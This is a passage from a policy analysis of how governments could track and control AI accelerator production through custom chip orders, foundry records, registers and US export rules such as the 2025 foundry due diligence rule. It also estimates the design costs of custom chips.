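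An overseer who misunderstood the design could make larger errors. If each chip contained two dies, 10,000 wafers would make only 200,000 chips. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, he was counting dies, so Epoch AI halves the figure to get the number of chips. The overseer also has to know which numerical precision a chip's peak performance rating refers to, because a chip rated at 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers usually performs at most half as many with 16-bit numbers.

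An overseer would be more likely to notice the memory order for 400,000 chips than the wafer order. At about $20,000 each, Epoch AI's median price for 3nm, the wafers would cost $200 million. They would make up 0.8% of TSMC's 3nm shipments in 2025. If each chip had as much memory as Jalapeño, the memory would cost roughly $1.3 billion at $15 per gigabyte, the middle of Epoch AI's price range. That is nearly 4% of the world market in 2025.

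### How outsiders count custom chips

Custom chips are easier to trace than merchant chips if their owner cooperates, because all the chips of one design usually have the same owner and run at a few sites. Merchant chips can pass through resellers, and smugglers exploit this. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

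Custom chips are harder to count than Nvidia's if their owner doesn't cooperate. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, journalists and analysts learn its prices, and customers and reviewers test its products. A company that makes chips for itself may publish none of this information, so outsiders have to infer the number of chips from other companies' accounts.

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI starts with Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, and custom accelerators accounted for roughly 65% of that, or $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes around 90% of the custom accelerator revenue, or about $12 billion, to Google. As a check, it applies the growth in Google's capital spending in 2025, around 75%, to its estimate of Google's TPU spending in 2024, which gives $12 billion to $13 billion.

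Epoch AI then estimates what it costs to make each type of TPU by adding up the die, memory, packaging and other parts. Broadcom's profit margin turns this into the price Google pays:

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

Google's Ironwood chip costs around $5,000 to make. At a 60% margin the price would be $12,500, close to Epoch AI's median of $12,000. The margin is an estimate, and the price would be $10,000 at 50% and about $14,300 at 65%.

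Dividing total spending by price gives the number of chips, but the answer depends on which chips Google bought. The $12 billion would pay for a million Ironwoods, or 2.9 million of the older TPU v6e at $4,100 each. Epoch AI therefore estimates which chips Broadcom was making in each quarter, relying heavily on conversations with people who know the TPU business. It runs the calculation many times with different inputs to produce a range. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* gives a more recent figure of about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up 65% from the quarter before.

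Such estimates can be far off, as they were for Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI used satellite images and company statements to estimate that about a million of the chips were at two campuses used by Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi. To estimate Amazon's total, it then had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were at those campuses and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. Its first published estimate, in January 2026, was 2.5 million. A month later, Amazon said it had 1.4 million. The count for the two campuses fits within that total, so the error more likely came from the guesses about shares.

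Epoch AI's first Trainium2 estimate was therefore almost 80% too high. Its Nvidia model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips by October 2025, while the company's figures are 4 million and 3 million, so the errors are 15% or less. This comparison makes the Nvidia model look a little more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI took the company's disclosure into account when it set some prices. Even so, the Trainium2 error was much larger than the Nvidia errors, and Epoch AI doesn't track Microsoft's, Meta's or Tesla's chips. An overseer with access to the foundry's and packaging firm's records could avoid most of this guesswork.

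Some custom chips are also starting to reach outside customers. Google Cloud began to record revenue from sales of TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to offer Trainium to customers beyond its own operations, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, says demand for TPUs comes from nearly 100 customers. Many of those customers may only rent TPUs. But as sales grow, an overseer who knows which firm ordered a chip will learn less from that about who owns it, while published revenue will make the total easier to estimate.

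### Registers, customer checks and reports of large orders

The simplest proposals would give an overseer access to records that companies already keep. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose an international register of advanced AI chips in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). An international body would first have to define which chips the register covers. Factories and suppliers would then report how many of these chips they make, their specifications and who buys them, and the body would check the reports through regular and surprise audits.

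Custom chips suit a register of large holdings. The overseer could open an entry at tape-out, name the commissioning firm and add chips as the packaging firm finishes them. As long as the owner kept the chips, the overseer would need to update the entry only when the owner moved or scrapped them. For merchant chips, the overseer would also have to record every resale.

Foundries could also check their customers. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the engineer Samar Ansari describes checks that cloud providers could use to confirm a customer's identity, its ultimate owners and the stated purpose of the computing. A foundry could do the same checks before accepting a tape-out, and would have far fewer customers to check than a large cloud provider. But it would have to identify who will own the finished chips, not just the design partner. It would also have no good way to test whether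 the stated purpose was true.

A rule that required companies to report large chip orders would need a threshold. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, used 10²⁰ operations per second as part of its definition of a large computing cluster. If the same figure applied to chip orders, an order would reach it at 20,000 chips, or about 500 wafers, assuming each chip has a peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the illustrative prices used earlier, a firm needs at least 42,000 chips to recover the cost of a $500 million design, so it would have to report. A firm with a $75 million design can break even at 6,250 chips, so it might stay below the threshold.

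A buyer might also split a large order into several small ones. The foundry could counter this by counting all the wafers it prints from one mask set. To avoid that count, the buyer would have to pay around $40 million for another 3nm set.

### Features agreed at the design stage

Some researchers want chips to enforce limits or measure their own use. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks in each accelerator. Each block would cryptographically verify the chip's licence and let a piece of essential circuitry run only while the licence was valid. A licence would allow a limited amount of use, so the blocks could also meter computation. The owner would need new licences from the issuer because old ones could not be reused.

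The blocks would take up little space. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Petrie argues that adding them would be routine, since chips already contain many blocks from outside suppliers. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough once designers add protection against someone who measures the chip's power use or disturbs its voltage. If every block were twice as large, the blocks would still use only 1% of the H100's transistors.

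Designers could also adapt the H100's existing performance counters. This would be cheap, but Ansari considers it the weakest option against a determined owner, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging. Alternatively, designers could use a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that goes in and out of the AI chip. That would be easier to protect, but it might slow the chip down, and a single failure could defeat it.

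The design stage of a custom chip is a convenient time to agree on such features, because the circuit is still easy to change and an overseer deals only with the commissioning firm and its design partner. If Broadcom and Marvell both adopted a security block, it could be built into most new custom chips, and each new generation is another chance to add one.

Custom chips have a serious disadvantage, though, because the owner decides the chip's architecture and writes much of its software, and so could leave a way around the security blocks. Nvidia designs chips that other companies will operate, so it could in principle help to enforce limits on them. For custom chips, an overseer would need an outside party to supply the blocks, and inspectors to compare finished chips with an approved layout. Ansari argues that the realistic aim is to make tampering detectable, since no chip can resist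 every attack.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. The ones most relevant to chip orders fall into four groups:

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or systems exist | Physical inspection, analysis of trade data |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, customer checks, location tracking by software |
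| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, off-switches |
| Speculative | Concept only | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties |

The ratings are Ansari's own judgement, based on published work rather than a survey of experts, and they leave out who would support or oppose each mechanism. But the broad pattern is convincing. Registers and customer checks depend mostly on records that companies already have, whereas metering and off-switches need new circuits that no one has yet tested against physical attack. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) likewise describes enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals, not designs engineers could build.

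Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely. That could be too slow, because the scheme relies on a few foundries making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks their dominance could weaken between about 2032 and 2036. The mechanisms might spread faster in custom chips, since one company can change its whole next generation of chips at once.

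Location tracking is closer to use. A chip answers a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The US Chip Security Act, a bill still before Congress in November 2026, would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's staff had told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this. The requirement would apply to chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would not cover a custom chip that stayed in an American data centre.

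### Trade secrets

Companies have good reason to object to handing over these records. A competitor could learn a lot from an unreleased chip's specifications and volume, and a register would put every company's plans in one place, where a spy or a departing official could take them. Ansari's list of the risks of overseeing compute includes leaks of commercial and strategic information and misuse of a chip register by an oppressive government.

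To estimate computing capacity, an overseer needs only the owner's name, the number of chips, their peak performance and memory, and the sites where they will run. Companies have already published some of this information, including Amazon's Trainium2 total and Jalapeño's specifications. The chip's layout could stay at the foundry, where inspectors could consult it if they had a reason.

Secrecy matters most before a company announces a chip, so a rule could require companies to report only a broad range of planned capacity at tape-out and exact figures at delivery. The overseer's early warning would be less precise, but estimates based on wafers are already uncertain by a factor of more than three. This rule would not help a newcomer that wanted to hide the existence of its project, and finding newcomers is one of the main reasons to watch chip orders.

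### Checking what companies report

A company might also report false figures. Ansari notes that rules based on computing power in the EU and the United States have relied on companies' own reports, with no independent technical check. Chip orders are easier to check, because several companies keep records of the same chips.

Suppose a firm received 400,000 chips from 10,000 wafers but declared only 300,000. A die yield of about 50% would explain the lower number, so the wafer records would not prove that the firm was lying. The memory records would be harder to explain, because the firm would have bought enough memory for at least 400,000 chips, and packaging normally wastes only 1% to 5% of it. The firm could claim that it had stockpiled the rest, as Chinese buyers reportedly did in late 2024 before US export controls took effect. An inspector could then ask to see the unused memory.

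This check works best when the records come from unrelated companies. TSMC makes the wafers and packages the chips for OpenAI, so its wafer and packaging records are not independent. The memory comes from other manufacturers, which would also have to falsify their records to defeat the check.

After delivery, inspectors could check a sample of the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests confirming the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction. If a firm had secretly moved 1% of its 400,000 chips, an inspector who asked to see 300 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. The firm could say the missing chip had broken, so inspectors would also need proof of destruction.

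The inspections would have to be unannounced. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill allows "periodic" audits, which could give a company time to move things before the auditors arrive.

These checks can establish how many chips a firm has and where they are, but a false report about how the chips are used would be much harder to catch. Operators could keep a list of the jobs their chips run, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they could probably falsify a list that gave little detail, for example by making one large job look like several smaller ones.

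## Have governments used chip orders as a point of control?

The United States has used chip orders as a point of control, but mainly to keep AI chips out of China. Since January 2025, foundries and packaging firms have had to treat almost any modern processor as a restricted AI chip until someone the government trusts vouches for it. The rule makes foundries scrutinize unfamiliar customers, but it requires very little information from them about Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, four of the five companies with custom AI chips in service or shipping.

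### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

In October 2024, TechInsights took apart an AI processor from the Chinese technology company Huawei and found a die made by TSMC. US export controls had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The die matched a design that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

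Huawei obtained millions of dies through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), which quotes a letter from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar. In April 2025, Reuters reported an estimate of nearly three million dies and said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. It is unclear whether TSMC has paid a penalty. The Commerce Department added Sophgo to its Entity List in January 2025, so companies now need a licence to supply it with anything covered by US export rules.

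Three million dies would be hard to overlook. At 40 good dies per wafer, they would take 75,000 wafers, or about 3,100 a month for two years. TSMC knew the customer's name, the process node, the layout and the number of wafers, but apparently not where the dies went after Sophgo took delivery.

TSMC may not have known that it was making an AI chip. In its January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, explains how customers can mislead a foundry. A customer can understate the chip's performance. The contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. A customer can also order dies that look modest on their own and pay another company to put several in one package.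 *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also describes foundries as struggling to detect false statements about performance.

In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised foundries that a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory probably needed a licence. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limits, and foundries had no guidance for those chips.

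### Presumed to be an AI chip

The January 2025 rule reverses the burden of proof. It covers logic chips made at the 16nm or 14nm node or below, and any with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which replaced flat ones at about that node. A foundry or packaging firm that wants to export such a chip, or move it between or within foreign countries, must presume that it is a restricted data centre processor. Unless the firm can rebut that presumption, it must follow the licensing rules for those processors. As first written, those rules applied to every destination.

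The legal test for a restricted chip uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = (trillions of operations per second) × (bits per number)

A chip falls into the most tightly controlled class if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Microsoft's Maia 200 performs just over 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of just over 40,000, more than eight times the first limit. The density test covers smaller chips that a buyer might use in large numbers. For example, a 300 mm² die with a TPP of 1,800 has a density of 6, so it is restricted even though its TPP is far below 4,800.

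BIS doesn't expect foundries to measure any of this. Where the rule can't rely on the designer, it relies on the node, which the foundry always knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry can get from whoever does the packaging.

### Three ways to rebut the presumption

| Route | Who vouches for the chip | What they have to attest |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | An approved or authorised designer | TPP and performance density are below the limits |
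| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry, if it packages the chip outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China | The package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors |
| Packaging by another firm | One of 24 approved packaging companies | The package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors |

Packages without high-bandwidth memory have a higher transistor limit of 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028, though BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to carry over.

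The foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors the node fits into a square millimetre. This tends to overstate the number, so a chip that passes is safely below the limit. If a chip fails narrowly, the foundry can use design software to estimate the number more closely from the layout. The result depends heavily on the node. TSMC's 16nm process fits roughly 30 million transistors into a square millimetre, so even an 800 mm² die counts as only 24 billion. If a 3nm process is assumed to fit 200 million, a 150 mm² die counts as 30 billion and an 800 mm² die as 160 billion.

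BIS named 33 approved designers when it published the rule. They include Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, along with the design partners Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek. Authorised designers are a broader group that needs no individual approval. An authorised designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country that BIS lists as an export-control partner, and must have no ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. It must also agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS.

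None of the three routes works for a real AI accelerator, because the presumption is correct. A trusted designer still has an advantage, because the original rule kept two licence exemptions for chips from approved or authorised designers. One lets companies ship restricted chips to private firms outside the embargoed countries for development, production or storage. A foundry can use it, for instance, to send accelerator dies to a packaging company without applying for a licence.

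If the rule had applied in 2023, TSMC would have had to seek a licence or refuse Sophgo's order, even without knowing about Huawei. Sophgo is Chinese, so it could not have been approved or authorised, and only the packaging routes would have remained. TSMC's 7nm process fits about 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, so a die reaches 30 billion at around 330 mm², and large accelerators are usually well above that size. A front company with convincing owners in Japan or Germany would have been harder to stop.

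### Customer checks and quarterly reports

BIS tries to catch such fronts with a form of 21 yes-or-no questions, which the foundry completes for each authorised designer. Some ask about signs that the company may not exist, such as a missing website or an invalid address. Others ask whether the company, its managers or its owners appear on US screening lists. The rest cover suspicious behaviour, such as overpaying, refusing to discuss end users, or naming a freight company as the final destination. If the foundry can't explain a "yes", it has to investigate further before it ships.

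A well-funded front could pass most of these checks, since a website and an office cost very little. The most useful check is probably whether the quantity ordered fits the company's size. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, Sophgo's 75,000 wafers would cost $750 million, which is a lot for a little-known designer without an obvious product.

Foundries also send BIS a quarterly report on the restricted chips they have made for authorised designers. It contains the designer's name and address, the completed form, the product names and the number of chips sold. BIS gave this job to foundries because few of them can make such chips, and they can report on, and help verify, a much larger number of designers and packaging firms.

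The reports take little work but arrive late. BIS estimated that the rule's new reports and requests would amount to 1,704 submissions and take 385 hours, less than 14 minutes each. One reporting period runs from November to January, and the report is due 30 days later, so BIS might not learn about a chip shipped on 1 November until early March, long after it would have learned of the chip from the design contract.

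The larger gap is that foundries don't have to report on approved designers, so most companies that order custom chips don't appear in the reports.

| Commissioning firm | Position under the January 2025 list | Would the foundry report its restricted chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Tesla | Approved | No |
| OpenAI, Fujitsu | Not listed, though their design partner, Broadcom, is approved | Only if Broadcom doesn't count as the designer |
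| ByteDance | Ineligible, as a Chinese company | No, but the chips would need a licence |

OpenAI's position is uncertain because the rule defines foundries and packaging firms but not designers, and both OpenAI and Broadcom worked on Jalapeño's design. If Broadcom is the designer, TSMC can ship the chip without mentioning OpenAI to BIS. This probably doesn't matter for keeping chips out of China, since BIS trusts Broadcom to describe the chip accurately. But an overseer tracking which AI developers were building up computing power would want OpenAI's name.

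### What has become of the rule

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | The rule takes effect, with compliance required from 31 January |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce a related rule, the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 7 April 2026 | BIS delays the narrowing of authorised-designer status |
| August 2026 | The House committee publishes Moolenaar's request to confirm that the foundry rule still applies |
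| 19 November 2026 | A new rule narrows the ways to rebut the presumption |
| 31 December 2026 | Broad authorised-designer status is due to end |

The foundry rule was in doubt for well over a year because it depended on the AI Diffusion Rule, also from January 2025, which had created the worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, a foundry could argue that a die sent to an unapproved designer outside China no longer needed a licence, despite the presumption. Moolenaar warned that this reading would reopen the route that Huawei had used. He also noted that many chip companies already seemed to be following the stricter interpretation, so the doubt may have had limited practical effect.

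The new rule, from November 2026, is mostly about remote access to AI chips. BIS (2026) announced that the rule had been written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the exemption for development, production and storage. It also leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption for chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorised, and which ways remain depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. The foundry rule is therefore still in force in December 2026, and stricter than before.

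The US government has cut back much of the role of approved packaging firms, whose assurances had been a fast way to clear chips for designers in third countries, according to 이 (2026). The change was meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering chips through shell companies in those countries. The report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, published in a South Korean technology newspaper, also describes concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packaging firms.

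TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers within days. Morales (2026) notes in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the rule covers decade-old nodes and threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. Foundries can no longer take a customer's word for a chip's performance. A single 16nm die is very unlikely to contain 30 billion transistors, so under the 2025 rule an approved packaging firm could have cleared most of these chips easily. Without that route, many harmless chips have to wait for other proof. The government will stop more shell companies, but it is delaying a great many orders to find the few that come from them.

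The authorised group is also due to shrink after 31 December 2026. BIS had planned to narrow it on 13 April, but its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to give companies more time to apply for approval and BIS more time to process the applications. After the new date, a company in a partner country will count as authorised only if it has applied for approval, and only for 180 days after applying. A company that applies on 31 December would keep the status until the end of June 2027. BIS expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

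The quarterly reports could then become less informative, because they cover only authorised designers and each company that wins approval drops out of them. In return, BIS examines the company more closely once, when it applies.

### Controlling use as well as supply

The November rule goes beyond chip orders by controlling who uses the computing power. A company now needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total TPP of 12 million, counted across linked data centres. Only about 300 chips like Maia 200, each with a TPP of about 40,000, would reach it.

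This control can apply to custom chips that their owner never sells. For example, a cloud company could ship its own accelerators to its data centre abroad and later start renting them to a Chinese customer. The control covers this change of use even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already providing this much computing to such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

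The rule also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. American companies can send chips to their own sites there without a licence, but the exporter has to report the shipment. This seems to be one of the few cases in which the government would routinely learn about an approved company's custom chips.

### Cutting off design software

A government can also intervene at the design stage, before a chip is ordered. In late May 2025, the Commerce Department told the three leading suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, that they needed licences to supply customers in China. It withdrew the requirement about six weeks later, in early July, as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its controls on rare earth exports.

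Design software is part of NRE, but the restriction denied access to it rather than raising its price. A large chip project could absorb a price several times higher but could not easily do without the software, because foundries prepare their layout rules and data for these tools. Chinese designers could presumably keep using installed copies until their licence keys expired, so the six-week restriction was probably too short to stop many projects. BIS had clarified in December 2024 that its controls covered certain software keys, which would make a longer ban harder to evade.

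A ban on chip design software is a crude way to oversee AI chips, because it affects designers of phone and car chips as much as designers of accelerators. A licensing system could show which designers were working on AI if applicants had to describe their chips. The Commerce Department gave up its restriction in exchange for a concession on minerals, so a regulator could hardly have counted on it as a permanent source of this information.

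Software vendors can also be wrong about who their customers are. In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million for selling design tools to a Chinese military university that had bought them under another name.

### The Chip Security Act and the White House accord

The Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for exported AI chips, has been before Congress since May 2025. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The requirement would apply even if the owner never sold the chips, so Google would have to comply if it sent its TPUs to its own data centre in Singapore, but not if it installed them in Iowa.

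American policy on AI developers has so far done little about the chips they order. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Reuters reported in December that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. All but SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, are known to order or design AI accelerators or to be preparing to.

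The accord applies to these companies as developers of AI, whether or not they design chips. Amazon and Microsoft, which both have large custom chip programmes, have not signed it. An auditor checking a company's internal controls might well come across its chip plans, but the published commitments don't appear to require the company to disclose them.

### Does anyone have to report a custom chip?

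No US law appears to require an American company to tell the government that it is designing an AI chip for its own use. The 2023 executive order on large computing clusters would have revealed many custom chips once they were installed, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much computation they used in training, but not who designed the chips.

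Listed companies have to tell investors about major commitments, but they can leave out anything they don't think matters to investors, and often the customer's name too.

The application to become an approved designer comes closest to an advance report. The applicant must list the advanced logic chips it expects to design, with their performance and intended uses, and describe its owners and any ties to governments or armed forces. It must also promptly report important changes and agree to inspections by US officials. According to BIS, a company with "credible plans" to design chips can apply even if it has never made one. A newcomer such as Anthropic could therefore give BIS, well before tape-out, almost exactly the information an overseer would want.

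But the application is optional, and BIS says that rejecting one creates no new licence requirement. A newcomer with an approved design partner may have no reason to apply. The 33 companies on the first list didn't have to apply, because BIS selected them based on their compliance records and the information it already had.

BIS has kept the right to demand reports from approved designers, but only if they raise national security or foreign policy concerns. Its authority also depends on exports. That authority covers most custom chips today because TSMC makes them in Taiwan with American technology, and dies often change hands there before they are finished. The foundry rule would not apply to chips made, packaged and installed entirely within the United States, because there would be no export.

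## Can a custom chip be had for less?

American companies don't appear to have to tell the government when they design an AI chip for their own use. An overseer who relies on high design costs to keep the number of buyers small therefore needs to know how far those costs can be reduced. The range used so far, $100 million to $500 million for a large accelerator, assumes that the buyer chooses a 3nm or 2nm process node, needs a largely new design, and pays for it alone. A buyer could spend less by using an older node, reusing parts of an existing design, or sharing the cost, but would usually get a weaker chip or become dependent on a supplier.

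### Older process nodes

A chip on an older node costs less to design but more to build and run. Khazraee and colleagues calculated both costs for their 2017 neural-network chip. The table gives capacity in TOps/s (trillions of operations per second). Lifetime cost covers the servers, their electricity and their share of a data centre.

| | 40nm | 28nm | 16nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRE | $3.26 million | $4.30 million | $8.62 million |
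| Lifetime cost per TOps/s | $100.4 | $44.3 | $17.8 |
| Power per TOps/s | 19.6 W | 7.4 W | 2.7 W |
| Capacity of one server | 118 TOps/s | 470 TOps/s | 1,176 TOps/s |

They left out nodes older than 40nm because those chips would have responded too slowly. If a buyer needs *D* TOps/s, its total cost is the NRE plus *D* times the lifetime cost. The 28nm and 16nm chips cost the same when

$4.301 million + $44.28 × *D* = $8.616 million + $17.78 × *D*

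This gives *D* ≈ 163,000 TOps/s, or about 138 of the 16nm servers. A buyer that needs between about 18,600 and 163,000 TOps/s should choose 28nm, and one that needs less should choose 40nm. At 163,000 TOps/s, the 16nm and 28nm chips each cost $11.5 million in total, whereas the GPUs in the comparison would have cost $2.9 billion. Khazraee and colleagues concluded that designing for the newest node can be a mistake when demand is uncertain.

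Large AI developers passed this crossover long ago. Shan and colleagues give the latest version of Jalapeño a peak of 13,400 TOps/s, so about a dozen chips would reach 163,000 TOps/s. The comparison is loose because Jalapeño's figure is for very short, 4-bit numbers. Design costs have also risen since 2017, which raises the crossover further. Suppose a firm can design a 7nm chip for $75 million or a 3nm chip for $300 million. The 3nm chip has to save $225 million to make up the difference. If it cuts lifetime costs by 60%, as 16nm did compared with 28nm, it pays off once the firm would otherwise spend $375 million running the 7nm chips over their lives. If it cuts costs by only 20%, the firm would have to spend $1.1 billion on the 7nm chips before the switch paid off. The largest buyers spend far more than either amount, so older nodes make most sense for a firm with a few hundred million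 dollars of suitable work.

Electricity is a bigger obstacle than the lifetime cost suggests. Shan and colleagues say that data centre power limits OpenAI more than budget or floor space does. By the 2017 figures, a site with 100 megawatts for servers could hold 37 million TOps/s of 16nm chips but only 13 million of 28nm chips. If a firm couldn't get more power, choosing 28nm to save $4.3 million on design would reduce its computing capacity by almost two-thirds.

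Memory is less of a reason to avoid old nodes. OpenAI explains that processing a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while generating the response depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. A 7nm chip with the same high-bandwidth memory as a 3nm one could therefore generate text at a similar speed, at least for a small number of users at once. But the firm would pay just as much for the memory, which is the most expensive component. It would also need a memory interface that works at 7nm. If it couldn't license one comparable to Jalapeño's, which reads 15.4 terabytes a second, it would have to design one or accept slower memory.

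7nm is probably still usable for running frontier models, particularly where electricity is plentiful, but 28nm is too inefficient to be of much interest. A 7nm order would still fall under the US foundry rule.

A firm could start on an older node and move to a newer one when demand grows. Khazraee and colleagues found that a neural-network chip moved forward by one node had lifetime costs only about 6% higher than one designed for the new node from the start. The firm would have to pay for physical design and masks again, so this route mostly delays spending rather than avoiding it. That could still help a newcomer that is unsure how many chips it will need.

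### Reused chiplets

A designer can also divide a chip into several smaller dies, called chiplets, and join them in one package. Chiplets that appear in several products spread their design cost over all of them. For a package with one of each chiplet,

design cost per package = *F*₁/*N*₁ + *F*₂/*N*₂ + …

where *F*₁ is the cost of designing the first chiplet and *N*₁ is the number made for all products. Jalapeño already has a separate chiplet for its connections to other chips. If OpenAI kept it for the next generation, it would have less to redesign.

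*CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that estimates the cost of such systems. Its test case was a processor with 800 mm² of silicon, about the size of a large accelerator die. At 3nm, the cheapest configuration tested used nine chiplets of about 88 mm² each, because a defect in a small die wastes less silicon. But the paper's defect rate implies that only about 10% to 25% of single 800 mm² dies would work, depending on how defects cluster. Epoch AI puts the typical range for advanced nodes at 50% to 85%, so the test case probably exaggerates the benefit of small dies.

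The tool's results for design cost are less encouraging for a small buyer. Graening and colleagues modelled a system of four equal chiplets, three of them made in such large numbers that their NRE was negligible, and varied the production volume of the fourth. At low volumes, the fourth chiplet's NRE dominated the cost of the whole system, even though that chiplet was only a quarter of the silicon.

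When a firm makes only a small number of chips, the masks cost far more than the silicon. Graening and colleagues use a price of $0.29 per square millimetre for 3nm silicon, so the silicon in a 200 mm² chiplet costs $58 before allowing for defects. If a mask set costs $40 million, a firm would have to make about 690,000 of these chiplets to spend as much on silicon as on masks. A buyer that needs 20,000 would pay $2,000 per chiplet for the masks.

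Reuse can still reduce the total. If existing chiplets cut the cost of a $300 million design by a third, the NRE would fall to $200 million. At the illustrative prices used earlier, and with a custom chip that does 80% of a merchant chip's work, the break-even volume would fall from 25,000 chips to about 16,700. Dividing a design into several new chiplets would raise the total at low volume, because each different die needs its own masks or a share of a common set.

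How much a firm can reuse depends on what else it makes. Graening and colleagues criticise an earlier model for treating small chiplets as more reusable. They argue that a large chiplet with many features may suit more products if designers can switch off the parts they don't need, and they let users of their own model specify the amount of reuse. Google could share chiplets between its training and inference chips, and Meta could share them between successive generations of its chips. A newcomer with one product would benefit from reuse only if another company sold it finished chiplets. Design partners with many customers, such as Broadcom, would be well placed to sell them, but without such a market chiplets help established buyers most.

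### Shared masks and chips with a few custom layers

Several firms can share a mask set and split its cost, an arrangement known as a multi-project wafer. In CATCH, each firm pays in proportion to the area it uses. A lithography machine exposes at most 858 mm² at a time, so a firm with an 86 mm² design would pay a tenth of the cost, or $4 million for a $40 million set. A firm with an 800 mm² accelerator would use 93% of the area and save less than $3 million.

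Even for a small design, sharing a mask set saves money only at low volumes, because most of each wafer is filled with other firms' chips. Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 and has room for 60 exposures. A firm with a tenth of the area gets 60 dies from each wafer, at $333 each if no other firm needs more chips and it has to pay for the whole wafer. With its own masks it would get 600 dies, at $33 each. After 120,000 dies, the extra $300 per die cancels out the $36 million saved on masks. That many dies contain about as much silicon as 12,000 large accelerators.

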